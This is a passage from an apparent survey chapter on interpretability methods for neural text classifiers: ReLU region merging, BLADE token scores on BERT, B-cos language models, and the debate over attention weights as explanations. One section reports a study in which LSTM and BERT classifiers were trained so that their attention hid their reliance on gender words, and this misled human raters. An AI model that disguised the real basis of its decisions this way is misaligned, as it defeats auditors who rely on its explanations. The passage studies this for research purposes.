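Aletheia therefore merges regions. It groups neighbouring regions whose formulas have similar coefficients and constants, then attaches any group with too few training examples (fewer than 30, say) to the nearest large one. Finally, it fits a new linear model to the training examples in each group.

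How merging affects accuracy depends on the data. Sudjianto and colleagues measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and ran each comparison 100 times. On artificial data in which one class forms a ring around the other, merging left about nine regions and lowered the average AUC from 0.917 to 0.872, because a few linear pieces approximate a circle poorly. On the FICO credit records, merging left fewer than two regions on average, and the AUC went from 0.800 to 0.805. A single logistic regression was enough for these data. In a separate study of home loans, which used a much smaller network, merging cut 62 regions to three and raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839.

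Zhao and colleagues applied this to Yelp reviews, using 20,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, with about half of each set positive. They first varied the size of the network. Accuracy rose markedly as they increased the number of filters for each n-gram length from 3 to 20, then levelled off. Changing the number of hidden units made no consistent difference. They settled on 50 filters each for single words, pairs and triples, which gave 150 pooled values, followed by 30 hidden units.

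Without an L1 penalty, this network had 621 regions and labelled 90.7 per cent of the test reviews correctly. Zhao and colleagues added the penalty, which makes training minimise the usual error plus λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This pushes weights towards zero, and a hidden unit whose weights have all reached zero no longer separates one review from another. With λ = 0.01, the number of regions fell to 25. Among the settings that left fewer than ten regions, they chose λ = 1.2915, which did best on held-back training reviews. The resulting network had six regions and an accuracy of 90.67 per cent, or about three more errors per 10,000 reviews.

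Three of the six regions contained one test review each. The other three were very different from one another:

| Region | Test reviews | Positive reviews | Correct within the region | Correct if its formula labelled all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 4,755 | 43.5% | 81.9% | 90.67% |
| Positive | 2,957 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 68.58% |
| Negative | 2,285 | 0.9% | 99.0% | 81.20% |

The last column shows that the mixed region's formula alone would have labelled as many reviews correctly as the whole network did, so the other five formulas added nothing to the accuracy.

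Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Aletheia's merging procedure reduced the network to a single region. They then trained a network with the same kind of filters but a single linear layer in place of the hidden one, and it classified 90.84 per cent of the reviews correctly. That is 17 more reviews than the six-region network, too few to show that it is better, but there is no sign that it is worse. The method was useful mainly because it revealed that the hidden layer was unnecessary on this dataset. Without that layer, the plain trace from pooled values to n-grams is exact again. The paper doesn't include a dataset on which the hidden layer improved accuracy, which would be a harder test.

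### What the formulas explain

Zhao and colleagues call the result self-interpretable. The claim has a sound basis for the network before merging, since each formula gives that network's logit exactly. However, their explanations use only part of the formula. They define the importance of a pooled value as proportional to the size of its weight, although it adds its weight times its value to the logit. A filter with a weight of 0.065 and a pooled value of 1 adds 0.065, while a filter with a weight of 0.055 and a pooled value of 4 adds 0.22, yet the first counts as more important under their definition. All reviews in a region share the same weights, so the filters also have the same ranking for every review there, even if a filter found nothing in a particular review and its pooled value was zero.

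The group's 2020 paper had already stated that a predictor's contribution in a linear model is its coefficient times its value, provided the predictors are independent. PiML, a later software toolkit that includes most of Aletheia's functions, distinguishes a feature's "weight", which is how sensitive a prediction is to the feature, from its "effect", which is what the feature contributes (*Generalized Linear Models*). In a credit-data example from PiML's *ReLU Neural Network*, with each feature's average subtracted, the prediction for one customer is most sensitive to a variable called PAY_1, but PAY_3 contributes the most.

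Using weights alone also makes it hard to score phrases that several filters pick. In the 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues merged overlapping n-grams and added up their SHAP values. In one television review, the phrase "am extremely pleased with" got a score of 3.749 this way. In the Yelp tables, two filters pick "horrible we asked" from the same review. Adding their weights would not give the phrase's contribution, which also depends on pooled values that the tables don't list.

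The explanations also leave out the formula's constant. The positive region's formula ranks the 10,000 reviews nearly as well as the mixed region's, with an AUC of 0.964 against 0.970, yet it labels only 68.58 per cent of them correctly. Ranking well but labelling badly means the cut-off is in the wrong place, which points to the constant. Within its own region, this formula gave every review a probability of at least 0.93. A reader would want to know which words put those reviews in the positive region, but the weights inside the region don't show that.

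Filter 36, which has the highest positive weight in the mixed region, produces odd-looking highlights. In the five highest-scoring reviews in that region, it picked "seasonal", "night", "week", "evening" and "specials". It also has the highest weight in the positive region, where its picks include "morning", "weekends" and "deer". The network may have learned that satisfied customers tend to mention when they went out, in which case the highlights are faithful even though they look wrong. Or the words may be what Jacovi and colleagues call accidental n-grams, which score low but are selected because nothing else in the review scores higher. The pooled values would help to decide between these explanations. Zhao and colleagues instead discuss filters that pick phrases such as "highly recommended" and "is amazing".

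Merging simplifies the explanation but also changes it. Aletheia fits a new linear model to each merged region, so the new weights describe that model, not the original network. Only three of the eight filters with the highest positive weights in the mixed region are still in the top eight after merging. Filter 54, which picked "highly recommended" and "I recommend", drops out, and filter 77, which was not in the top eight for either the mixed or the positive region, moves to the top. The new weights are the right ones to show if the bank makes its predictions with the merged model, but they can mislead if it keeps the original network, even when the two models are equally accurate.

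The only evidence for the explanations is a set of tables listing n-grams from the reviews with the highest and lowest scores. These reviews are the easiest cases, and they include none of the network's 933 mistakes on the test set, 862 of which were in the mixed region. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at misclassified reviews in future work. They didn't check whether changing the listed n-grams would change the predictions. Because the formulas are exact, such a check matters less for the full weighted sum than it would for an approximation, but that exactness doesn't extend to a ranking by weight alone or to the weights of a refitted model.

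### Later work on the same idea

Later publications mostly restated the claim for ReLU networks in general. *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, describes the Yelp method's coefficients as exact and repeats that the method is comparable in accuracy to a more complex network. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) presents ReLU networks as exactly interpretable without post hoc explanations. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021) is more guarded, giving sparse ReLU networks four stars for explaining individual predictions but only two and a half for explaining the model as a whole.

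*REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026), a more substantial development from outside the bank, first trains a small network with one hidden layer to imitate a deep one. It then groups inputs by which of the small network's hidden units are on, and fits a linear model to each group, or regime. The paper tests this method on tables of data and on images, but not on text. On the tables, the method beat the other interpretable models tried, but ordinary neural networks and boosted trees were more accurate.

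REALM also addresses why an input belongs to its region. A separate linear classifier, the explanatory gate, learns to predict the regime from the input's features, so its weights show which features point to which regime. In the standard version, the gate only approximates the real assignment. In a variant, the gate makes the assignment itself, so the explanation no longer differs from the model. Cheng, Na and Li report competitive accuracy for this variant.

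They also give a mathematical reason to keep the number of regimes small. In an idealised model, each regime has a linear score and an input belongs to the one with the highest score. Let m be the winner's lead over the runner-up, σ the size of random noise in the input, B a limit on the size of the regimes' weight vectors, and K the number of regimes. Their bound on the chance that noise moves the input into another regime is informative only if

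m > 2σB √(2 ln(K − 1))

Going from 6 regimes to 621, the numbers in the Yelp experiment, doubles the lead required. More regimes also leave fewer training examples for each linear model. Cheng, Na and Li caution that the calculation holds everything else fixed, whereas in practice changing the number of regimes can also change the leads and improve the fit. In their experiments, the gate performed worst on a dataset of California house prices, for which they used 150 regimes, more than for any of their other datasets.

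## Max-pooling on top of a pre-trained language model

Kim's network and the bank's look up one embedding per word, so "plot" gets the same vector in "a dull plot" and "a plot to kill the king". A pre-trained language model gives each occurrence of a word its own vector, which usually makes a classifier more accurate. Developers can put max-pooling on top of such a model and still compute the trace easily, but it is harder to tell which words the trace corresponds to.

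### Vectors that depend on the sentence

BERT, a language model from 2018, is a transformer. It starts with an ordinary embedding for each token and passes these through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes each position's vector with a weighted average of the vectors at all positions, using weights that the network computes from the vectors. After a few layers, the vector at any position can depend on the whole sentence, so it is called contextual. BERT learned to produce these vectors by training on 3.3 billion words of text, filling in blanked-out words and judging whether one sentence followed another.

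A filter in Kim's network must span at least two words to detect the negation in "not good". BERT's vector at "good" can already encode that negation, so a filter that scores one token at a time can detect it.

*Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (Schmaltz, 2019; revised journal version, 2021) uses this idea in a classifier called BLADE, for "binary labeling via a convolutional decomposition". Each token is represented by 4,396 numbers, made up of its vectors from BERT's top four layers and an ordinary word embedding. The main version has 1,000 single-token filters, followed by max-pooling and a single linear layer. Training adjusts only the roughly 6.6 million new parameters and leaves BERT's 340 million frozen.

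Freezing BERT lowers accuracy only slightly. On film reviews, a smaller BERT with all its parameters retrained labelled 93.2 per cent correctly. The max-pooled classifier reached 91.8 per cent with the same BERT frozen, and 93.0 per cent with a larger frozen BERT.

### From sentence labels to token scores

Schmaltz wanted to label individual tokens with a classifier that had seen only labels for whole sentences. BLADE therefore follows each pooled value back to its source, as in the trace, and gives token n a score for class k:

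s_k(n) = b_k + Σ_j c_nj · W_kj · p_j

Here c_nj is 1 if token n is part of the n-gram that filter j kept, and 0 otherwise. The pooled values are p_j, the weights are W_kj, and the logit's bias is b_k. A token gets the label of the class for which it scores higher.

With single-token filters, each pooled value is assigned to exactly one token. If the bias is left out, the token scores for a class therefore add up to Σ_j W_kj p_j, the logit minus its bias. The formula adds the bias to every token's score, so including it would count it 20 times in a 20-token sentence.

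The word scores no longer add up correctly when a filter spans more than one word, because the formula gives the filter's full contribution to each word. Suppose a three-word filter with a weight of 1 keeps "a superb film" at a value of 3.0. The filter adds 3.0 to the logit, but the formula gives 3.0 to each of the three words, for a total of 9.0. The slot scores of Jacovi and colleagues would divide the 3.0 among the words. In a network with filters of three, four and five words, the formula also counts the longer filters more times than the shorter ones.

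A smaller discrepancy arises because BERT splits rare words into pieces. Schmaltz scores each of these words by averaging the scores of its pieces, whereas adding them would have preserved the total.

### Finding learners' mistakes

The main test used the FCE dataset, which contains sentences written by learners of English for the First Certificate exam. The classifiers trained on 28,700 sentences, labelled only by whether they contained a mistake. Schmaltz then used the token scores to mark wrong words in 2,700 new sentences, where about 15 per cent of tokens were wrong. In the table, precision is the percentage of marked tokens that were mistakes, recall is the percentage of mistakes that were marked, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time, comes from earlier work.

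| Method | Labels used in training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, single-token filters | Sentence | 47.67 | 36.70 | 41.47 |
| BERT, filters of 3 to 5 tokens | Sentence | 26.76 | 61.82 | 37.36 |
| LSTM | Token | 49.15 | 26.96 | 34.76 |
| No BERT, filters of 3 to 5 tokens | Sentence | 20.43 | 50.75 | 29.13 |
| Marking every token | None | 15.20 | 100.00 | 26.39 |
| Random guessing | None | 15.30 | 50.07 | 23.44 |
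| LSTM with attention, read through gradients | Sentence | 27.62 | 17.81 | 21.65 |
| LSTM, read through gradients | Sentence | 29.49 | 16.07 | 20.80 |

BLADE beat an LSTM trained on labels for individual tokens, but that LSTM did not have BERT's vectors. An LSTM with both scored much higher than BLADE, 57.28 against 44.98 on F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. A fair conclusion is that BLADE gets useful token labels from BERT without anyone having to mark individual mistakes.

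The two BERT versions classified sentences about equally well, with F1 scores of 86.28 and 86.35, but marked very different sets of words. The version with wider filters found more of the mistakes but also wrongly marked many more correct words. This would be expected if every token in a window gets full credit, although that version also had fewer filters (300 instead of 1,000).

The gradient read-outs, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word's embedding, had a lower F1 than random guessing. Their precision was nearly twice that of guessing, but they marked so few words that they found only about a sixth of the mistakes. Using the LSTM's attention weights instead raised F1 to 28.27. All these scores measure agreement with human annotators, so a read-out could lose points for accurately showing that a network had detected a mistake from a neighbouring word.

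### Looking up a similar training token

Schmaltz also uses the filters to connect a prediction to the training data, a method he calls exemplar auditing. With single-token filters, every token has a list of 1,000 filter scores, r_n. The software stores this list for each training token, along with its sentence, its label and the classifier's prediction. For a new token, it finds the stored list at the smallest Euclidean distance:

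nearest exemplar = the training token ñ that minimises ‖r_n − r_ñ‖

A user who sees a word marked as a mistake can look at its nearest exemplar, the most similar case from training, and judge whether the comparison makes sense. Exemplars can also filter the marked words, for example by a rule that accepts a word only if the classifier also marked its nearest exemplar and the exemplar's sentence really contained a mistake. This rule raised precision on the FCE test set from 47.67 to 56.79 and lowered recall from 36.70 to 26.74.

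Adding examples to the database can change the results without retraining. When Schmaltz added 2,000 correct news sentences to the test set, the classifier wrongly marked many of their words, and its F0.5 fell from 44.98 to 23.76. Applying the rule with only the original training sentences in the database raised the score to 28.66, and adding 50,000 other news sentences to the database, labelled as correct, raised it to 44.07.

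In the 2021 version, Schmaltz replaces the classifier's token labels with a vote among the eight nearest exemplars. Each vote combines the classifier's score for the exemplar with the true label of the exemplar's sentence, and closer exemplars count for more. The vote agreed with the classifier on 94.3 per cent of tokens in held-out data, though this overstates how closely the two match because most tokens are unmarked. They disagreed more often where the classifier was wrong. On the FCE test, the vote did slightly better than the classifier, with an F0.5 of 47.04.

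If the predictions come from the vote, a user can see which training examples produced each prediction and how much each example counted. However, which examples are close still depends on BERT and the filters, and the list of examples does not explain why they are close.

### The credited position and the word in it

BLADE's trace is exact for the last layers but not for the input words, because the vector at each position may contain information from anywhere in the sentence. If BLADE traces evidence for a negative label to "good" in "not good", that evidence may have come from "not". BERT could also gather the sentiment of the whole review in the vector at the final full stop, in which case a correct trace would highlight the full stop.

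Schmaltz trained a classifier to distinguish film reviews from versions that crowdworkers had edited slightly to reverse their sentiment. It was right about 80 per cent of the time. "Not" and "bad" occurred about equally often in both kinds of review, yet the token scores gave them opposite weightings. Longer phrases showed that the classifier had learned how the crowdworkers used these words, for example in awkward combinations. A highlight on "not" alone would leave out the context that made it informative.

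The FCE results show that the credited positions were often the right ones. Schmaltz suggests, but did not test, that BERT's training on blanked-out words matters here, because a small layer on top would struggle to correct a frozen network that already favoured certain parts of a sentence. Even so, in the 2019 version he calls the method "not suitable for model explainability in the formal sense" and presents it as a way to label tokens and extract features. His reason is that many settings of a large network's parameters can fit the same data, which makes any reading of them uncertain. The 2021 version therefore relies more on the matched training examples.

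### Exact attribution through a whole transformer

To explain the input words, an attribution has to continue below the pooled vectors and through every layer of the transformer. Several post hoc methods attempt this on ordinary models. *DePass* (2025) splits the vector at each position into one part per input token and carries the parts through to the last layer, where the tokens' contributions add up to the logit. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) compare three methods that work backwards from the logit, and point out that such methods need simplifying assumptions. Two of the three treat the attention weights as constants, although the weights also depend on the words, and the sums ignore the network's biases. Even when contributions add up exactly, there can be more than one way to divide the credit among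 the words, as the trace and the Shapley rule showed.

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, change the transformer itself. They remove every bias, so no part of the logit is left without a word to belong to. They also replace each linear step, which multiplies an input vector x by a weight vector, with

B-cos(x; w) = ŵ · x × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

where ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. The second factor shrinks the output when the input points in a different direction from the weights. With B = 1.5, the value used in the main experiments, an input with a cosine of 0.81 keeps 90 per cent of its output, while one with a cosine of 0.25 keeps half. Training therefore pushes the weights to line up with the patterns that matter for the task, and fewer words get large scores.

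For any one text, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula, W(x)x, as in the ReLU networks of Chu and colleagues but without a constant. The weights W(x) depend on all the words in the text. Multiplying each token's embedding by its part of W(x) gives that token's contribution, and the contributions add up to the logit.

That dependence matters for negation. Suppose the network gives "good" a logit of 2.5 on its own and "not good" a logit of −1.0. If "not" acts only by changing the coefficients for "good", the exact attribution is −1.0 for "good" and 0 for "not", even though deleting "not" would raise the logit by 3.5. Removing the biases makes the attributions add up to the logit, but they still leave out a word's influence on how the network treats other words.

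Wang and colleagues converted BERT and two related models and trained them on news topics (AG News), film reviews (IMDB) and hate speech (HateXplain). BERT's accuracy fell by about one point on the news and hate-speech data. On film reviews it fell from 94.06 to 89.85 per cent, and 20 rounds of additional pre-training raised it to 91.75 per cent.

They then measured comprehensiveness, averaged over several numbers of deleted tokens. The table compares the built-in explanation with the best post hoc method for each model, in percentage points.

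| Dataset | Ordinary BERT, best post hoc method | B-cos BERT, best post hoc method | B-cos BERT, built-in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 52.16 | 57.99 | 64.22 |
| IMDB | 58.29 | 70.05 | 75.33 |
| HateXplain | 44.86 | 44.93 | 59.66 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the average lead of 14.63 points over the best methods on ordinary BERT. That comparison is between two different classifiers, and one that relies on fewer words will usually lose more probability when those words are removed. On film reviews, LIME applied to the B-cos model already achieved more than two thirds of the lead. Comparing explanations of the same B-cos model is fairer, and the built-in explanation still leads by 5 to 15 points. Another test joined texts from different classes and checked whether the credit for each class fell on the right text. The built-in explanation came first on two datasets, but on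 film reviews it scored slightly lower than a Shapley method on ordinary BERT (70.27 against 71.29). Five student raters found the built-in explanations easier to understand than three post hoc alternatives.

The conversion can make a classifier worse in ways that average accuracy does not reveal. Annotators labelled 49 per cent of the HateXplain test posts containing the word "black" as abusive. Ordinary BERT gave that label to 53 per cent of them, the B-cos model with B = 1.5 to 57 per cent, and one with B = 2.5 to 74 per cent. Wang and colleagues note that clear explanations make such a bias easier to find, but the stronger pressure towards short explanations also increased this one.

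*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter text generator from the company Guide Labs. Between the transformer and the output layer, it has a layer of concepts with human-readable names, drawn from a library of over 33,000. The logit for each possible next token is the exact sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder that no concept accounts for, so the explanation is again exact only for the last layer. By the company's own measurements, the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10 per cent of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

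Madsen and colleagues use a separate method for the input words, replacing one token at a time with a blank and recording how far the logit falls. Steerling-8B was trained on texts with blanks, so these inputs resemble its training data, whereas an ordinary model might react to a blank unpredictably. Madsen and colleagues say their guarantees cover specific questions about an output, not every part of the network. The falls don't have to add up to the logit, because another word can take the place of a blanked one, as "wonderful" would for "superb" in the earlier review.

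## Attention weights used as highlights

Max-pooling keeps one position for each filter. Attention pooling keeps every position and averages their vectors, giving some positions more weight than others. If h_i is the vector for token i, the vector for the whole text is

c = a₁h₁ + … + a_N h_N

The network computes a raw score e_i from each h_i, and a softmax usually turns these scores into the weights a_i, which are never negative and always add up to 1. This gives developers one number per token without extra computation, and many colour the text with darker shades for larger weights.

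### Why the largest weight can matter least

Suppose a single linear layer turns c into the logit, z = v · c, where v comes from training. Then

z = a₁(v · h₁) + … + a_N(v · h_N)

Each token contributes its weight times a second number, v · h_i, which the colouring leaves out. Take the three-word review "superb moving film":

| Token | Weight | v · h | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
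| superb | 0.3 | 8 | 2.4 |
| moving | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| film | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The logit is 3.2, which gives a probability of 0.96 that the review is positive. The display would colour "film" darkest, although it contributes least. The large weight on "film" lowers the logit because it leaves less weight for the other two words. If "film" were removed and the other weights were rescaled to add up to 1, the logit would be 7.25.

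The contributions in the last column add up to the logit exactly, as in the trace. They share BLADE's limitation, since the vector at "film" may contain information from "superb". A hidden layer between the average and the logit would make the sum inexact.

### Training the weights to mark words

Rei and Søgaard (2018), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, wanted attention weights that would pick out the same words as human annotators, in a classifier trained only on sentence labels. Theirs is the LSTM with attention that Schmaltz compared with BLADE. Softmax tends to put most of the weight on one word, but a sentence can contain several grammatical mistakes or none. They therefore used the sigmoid function σ:

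ã_i = σ(e_i)

a_i = ã_i / (ã₁ + … + ã_N)

The network averages the vectors, weighted by a_i, and marks a word if its ã_i is above 0.5. Two extra losses shape these scores during training. One pushes the lowest ã_i in each sentence towards 0, since not every word should be marked. The other pushes the highest ã_i towards the sentence's label, so that a sentence with a mistake gets at least one high score and a correct sentence gets none.

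The 0.5 cut-off is meaningful only because of these losses. Halving every ã_i in a sentence would not change the weights a_i, and therefore the prediction, but it could leave every word unmarked.

Rei and Søgaard tested how well the method finds words that signal uncertainty (CoNLL 2010), learners' mistakes (FCE), and negative and positive phrases in tweets (SemEval). The table gives word-level F1 scores. The frequency method counts how often a word or phrase occurs in sentences with the positive label. The supervised tagger was trained on word labels.

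| Words to find | Attention weights | Gradients, same network | Frequency | Supervised tagger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 73.26 | 16.18 | 26.59 | 79.08 |
| Learners' mistakes | 28.27 | 21.65 | 24.63 | 34.76 |
| Negative phrases | 19.23 | 16.90 | 16.48 | 37.02 |
| Positive phrases | 30.45 | 27.92 | 21.51 | 42.24 |

The attention weights' result on uncertainty is impressive, but much of their lead over gradients comes from a good cut-off. The lead is smaller on mean average precision, which measures only how well a method ranks the words: the attention weights score 87.86 and gradients 80.38. On learners' mistakes, the attention weights did only slightly better than marking every token, and BLADE later did much better with BERT.

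In one example, the classifier for positive tweets and the classifier for negative tweets both gave "disappointing" a high weight. Rei and Søgaard explain that a negative word helps the positive-tweet classifier rule out a positive label. A weight has no sign, so the colouring can't show whether a word counted for or against the label.

In *Finding the Needle in a Haystack* (2023), Bujel, Caines and colleagues found that the method worked poorly on long documents. They added it to Longformer, a transformer that can process texts longer than BERT's usual limit of 512 tokens because most positions attend to only some of the others. On film reviews averaging 686 words, nearly every word got a score close to 1. In the positive reviews, the method highlighted 92 per cent of the words that annotators had marked, but fewer than 4 per cent of the words it highlighted were among those the annotators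 had marked. Bujel and colleagues attribute this to the extra losses, which adjust only the lowest and highest score in each text. They measured that only 5 per cent of tokens received a signal from these losses during training.

Their first remedy, ranked soft attention, pushes the highest scores, a fixed percentage of the total, towards the document's label and the rest towards 0. They set the percentage based on the share of words annotators had marked, so the method does use some word-level information. Their second remedy also replaces Longformer with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and runs it on each sentence separately. Attention pooling then combines the tokens of all the sentences.

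The experiments used film reviews and two sets of learners' essays, FCE and BEA 2019, labelled with the writer's level. The table gives F0.5 for individual words, because a method can raise its F1 by marking almost every word.

| Method | FCE essays | BEA essays | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 13.70 | 12.00 | 4.27 | 4.80 |
| Longformer's own attention weights | 15.57 | 14.99 | 5.19 | 5.02 |
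| Longformer, original losses | 17.64 | 14.59 | 4.43 | 5.40 |
| Longformer, ranked | 23.40 | 19.65 | 11.92 | 16.98 |
| RoBERTa by sentence, ranked | 23.19 | 20.22 | 20.12 | 22.70 |

Working by sentence clearly helped on the reviews and made training faster, but it made the document labels less accurate. On the FCE essays, document F1 fell from 89.10 with ranked Longformer to 81.32, though the test set had only 66 documents. The essay highlight scores are hard to interpret because the scoring counts grammatical mistakes as the correct highlights for a proficiency label. A classifier that judged proficiency by vocabulary would lose points for highlighting the words it relied on. Bujel and colleagues state that they sought plausible rationales, not faithful ones.

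### Changing the weights after training

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started a dispute over whether attention weights are faithful. Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights in trained classifiers and kept everything else the same. They first shuffled the weights among the tokens. Then, for each text, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would leave the output almost the same, and for many texts they found such weights easily. The original weights also correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) summarise these experiments and reply to them in *Attention is not not Explanation*.

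In the worked example, weights of 0 for "superb", 0.6 for "moving" and 0.4 for "film" also give a logit of exactly 3.2. The prediction would be the same, but "superb" would not be highlighted.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest, then checked whether the predicted class changed. They used Yahoo questions sorted by topic and three sets of reviews sorted by rating. In one model design, the last attention layer weighted whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Setting the largest weight to zero usually affected the output more than doing the same to a random one, but it changed the predicted class in only about 9 to 14 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset. Repetition probably explains part of this low rate, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

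Serrano and Smith then removed items one by one, starting with the largest weight, until the class changed. If the weights measured importance well, a few removals should be enough. They compared this order with one based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. In every model whose token vectors included context, texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered texts where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Multiplying each gradient by its weight often did slightly better. In the worked example, the gradient of the logit is v · h_i, so this product is the token's contribution.

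The layers below the attention greatly affected how many tokens had to be removed before the class changed. When a recurrent network, which processes the text word by word, had first spread information across the whole text, the class often changed only after a large share of the tokens had been removed. Without such layers, far fewer removals were needed, and attention weights did about as well as gradients or better. These simpler models were less accurate, by 3 to 6 percentage points for those that weighted words directly.

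### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any network would produce them. Finding other weights that give the same output is also unsurprising when film reviews average 179 tokens and the output is a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention provides *an* explanation, and that finding a second one does not make the first false.

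Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) proposed four tests and ran them on LSTM classifiers. The simplest gives every token the same weight. On two sets of news articles this lowered F1 by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets, reasoning that attention can't explain much in a classifier that doesn't need it. On hospital notes about diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test trains the same network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary when no one is trying to change them. They varied little on film-review sentences (SST) but widely on the notes of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace less striking there.

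The third test fixes the attention weights from a trained LSTM in a simpler network that processes each token without its context. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help the simpler network. The fourth test trains a complete second network, the adversary, to match the first one's outputs while giving the tokens different weights. The table shows the simpler network's F1 with weights from each source.

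| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights are clearly not arbitrary. But the adversary that supplied the IMDB weights scored 0.905, about the same as the original LSTM, even though its weights were poor guides for the simpler network. The test therefore measures whether weights identify generally useful words, not whether a particular classifier relied on them. The LSTM had also processed the whole text before computing its weights, so the weights might have passed on some information about the class, as the selector could in Zheng and colleagues' argument.

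Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations. Their adversarially trained models could not shift the weights as far as Jain and Wallace's search had, but still produced substantially different weights with nearly the same predictions. They accept that this should worry anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

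### Training a classifier to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, avoided the objection about detached weights by changing how the network trains. They chose a set of words, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the usual loss:

R = −λ log(1 − A)

Here A is the total attention weight on the chosen words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0.69λ if these words receive half of the attention and 0.01λ if they receive 1 per cent.

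In one task, classifiers had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues had removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data, which encouraged the classifiers to use gender. An LSTM classifier was right 96.4 per cent of the time and gave 50.3 per cent of its attention to gender words. When training penalised attention to those words, their share fell to 0.08 per cent and accuracy stayed at 96.4 per cent. A classifier trained without gender words was right only 93.3 per cent of the time. The difference in accuracy was larger when the task was to identify the person's gender. With the penalty, attention to gender words fell from 96.8 per cent to almost nothing and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, compared with 63.3 per cent for a classifier trained without those words.

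The method didn't always work. In one task, models judged a film-review sentence that was followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. Moving the LSTM's attention off the review lowered its accuracy from 76.9 to about 61 per cent, while BERT's accuracy barely fell.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which classifiers kept using the gender words. The LSTM copied the information into the vectors of neighbouring words. It still identified gender correctly more than 99 per cent of the time when the weights of the gender words were set to zero after training. A simpler model, with no connections between words before the attention layer, made the vectors of the gender words longer. A weight a hundred times smaller has the same effect on the sum if the vector is a hundred times longer. Setting the weights to zero reduced this model's accuracy to about 50 per cent.

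Three graduate students then looked at 50 highlighted biographies from each of several LSTM classifiers. With ordinary attention, they thought that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions. With the manipulated attention, they thought it had influenced none, although that classifier also relied on gender. They gave the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for how well they captured the reasons for the predictions, close to the 3.00 they gave the ordinary ones. Three raters are very few, but the accuracy figures alone show that an auditor who finds little attention on gender words can't conclude that the classifier ignores gender.

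### What remains of the claim

An attention weight is part of the model's computation. With a linear last layer, it is one of the two factors in each token's contribution. In models without contextual layers, a large weight is often a fair sign that a token is important. But the experiments are evidence against treating the weight alone as a measure of importance.

Later work has tried to fix the measure or use it more cautiously. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several fixes, including one that accounts for each vector's length. That would expose the simpler model's trick, but not the LSTM's. The paper also cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers worry about making attention faithful when other measures of importance already exist. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses attention over the sentences of a legal case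 as an explanation, following Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument, but also checks whether removing the most attended sentences changes the prediction.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example from text generation, in which a language model is told not to use a certain word. In the difficult cases, the model's average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when it used the word anyway and 0.012 when it avoided it. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 either way. The paper calls attention weights a "routing" signal because they show where information can flow from but not what the model does with it.

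### Learning highlights from attention patterns

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trains a small network, ExpNet, to turn BERT's attention weights into highlights. BERT adds a special token to each text and classifies the text from that token's final vector. Its last layer has 12 attention heads, each of which produces its own set of weights. For each word piece, ExpNet receives the 12 weights from the special token to that piece and the 12 weights in the other direction. It passes these 24 numbers through a hidden layer of 16 units to produce a score between 0 and 1.

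ExpNet learns from texts in which the important words are already marked. HateXplain already had human markings. For film-review sentences (SST-2) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA), the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training texts, and people marked the test texts. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two datasets at a time, tested it on the third, and compared it with 12 other methods and with random marking. The scores are F1 against the human markings.

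| Test dataset | ExpNet | Best other method | Random marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.258 |
| CoLA | 0.468 | 0.356 | 0.387 |
| HateXplain | 0.473 | 0.396 | 0.293 |

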